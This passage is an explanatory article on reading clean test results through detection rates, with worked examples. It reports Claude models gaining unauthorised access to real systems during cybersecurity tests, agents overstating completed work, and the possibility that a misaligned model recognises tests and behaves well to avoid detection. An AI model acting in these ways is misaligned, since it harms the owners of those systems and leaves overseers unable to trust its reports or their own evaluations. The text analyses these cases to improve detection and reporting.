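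How much it matters that a document is not on the agent's list depends on the question. If a document has a 5% chance of matching before the search, then at GPT-6.1-Sol's average rates it has about a 2% chance if the agent doesn't list it. For someone asking about that one document, "probably not" is a fair answer. But in a collection of 10,000 documents with 500 matches, the list would omit about 186 of the matches, so a lawyer who needs every relevant case can't treat it as complete.

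### Safety tests that find nothing

AI developers face the same problem when they look for dangerous behaviour in their own models. By July 30, 2026, Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan relied on a search by agents, which missed a set of records. The company noticed the missing set in August and found a fourth incident in it. The scan's failure to report that incident was not evidence that it hadn't happened, because the scan had never covered those records.

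Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding known cases is a useful check on the detection rate, but four are too few to show that the rate is high. A search that catches 80% of incidents would find all four 41% of the time, and one that catches only half would still find all four 6% of the time. All four also occurred in tests built by the same partner, so they are weak evidence of how well the search would find a different kind of incident.

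Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a larger argument of this kind. It concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from *misalignment*, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, is low, partly on the grounds that severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed in the company's assessment of its models. How reassuring this is depends on how likely the assessment was to detect such misalignment. For example, if the chance of misalignment were 10% beforehand, a clean result would lower it to 1.1% with a 90% detection rate, but only to 5.3% with a 50% rate.

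The detection rate is hard to know here because a model may recognise that it is being tested, which the report lists as a limitation. A misaligned model that recognised every test and behaved well would produce the same clean results as a safe one, so those results would not be evidence of safety.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR, a group that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based partly on examples withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's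 monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

One can accept that the risk is low and still doubt the tests. If a model can't cause a catastrophe, the risk is low whether or not the tests would reveal its aims. But this reason will weaken as models become more capable, and the argument for low risk will then have to rely more on a clean assessment.

METR's review also states its limits, so a reader can judge what it could have missed. Jurkovic and colleagues say that they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, that their review was relatively lightweight, and that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.

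### What a useful report states

The odds rule shows what the recipient of a clean report needs to know. Let c be the share of the material that the agent read, r the chance that it reports a defect it has read, and u the chance that it reports one it has not. If the defect is equally likely to be anywhere, then

detection rate = c × r + (1 − c) × u

The report should therefore state what the agent checked, what it did not check, and how often this kind of check finds a defect when one exists.

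One of the OverclaimBench runs shows the value of the first two. Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, named the groups they came from, and called the largest unread group "the main gap in what I'm telling you". Suppose there was a 30% chance that one of the proofs contained a certain error, and the agent found nothing. With the rates of 83.2% and 1.8%, the detection rate is about 27% and the chance of an error falls to 24%. The 166 unread proofs account for 22 of those 24 percentage points, so the user knows where to look. If a reviewer with the same 83.2% detection rate reads the rest and finds nothing, the chance falls to 7%.

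Yang and colleagues recommend that agents reporting completed work state which version they checked, under what conditions, what record supports the claim, and what remains unverified. To report its result without overstating it, the agent with the plugin could have written that the plugin started in 19 milliseconds with a stand-in, and that it had not yet checked whether the plugin would start in the real program.

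A program can check coverage by listing the unopened files from the record, as OverclaimBench does, so users don't have to rely on the agent's own account. The detection rate is harder to obtain. An agent's confidence is a poor guide to it, as the shopping agents showed, so someone has to plant known defects and count how many the agent reports. A small trial gives only a rough estimate. If an agent finds 8 of 10 planted defects, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%, and a clean report could lower a 30% risk to anywhere from 1% to 19%. If the planted defects are easier to find than real ones, the remaining risk is higher.
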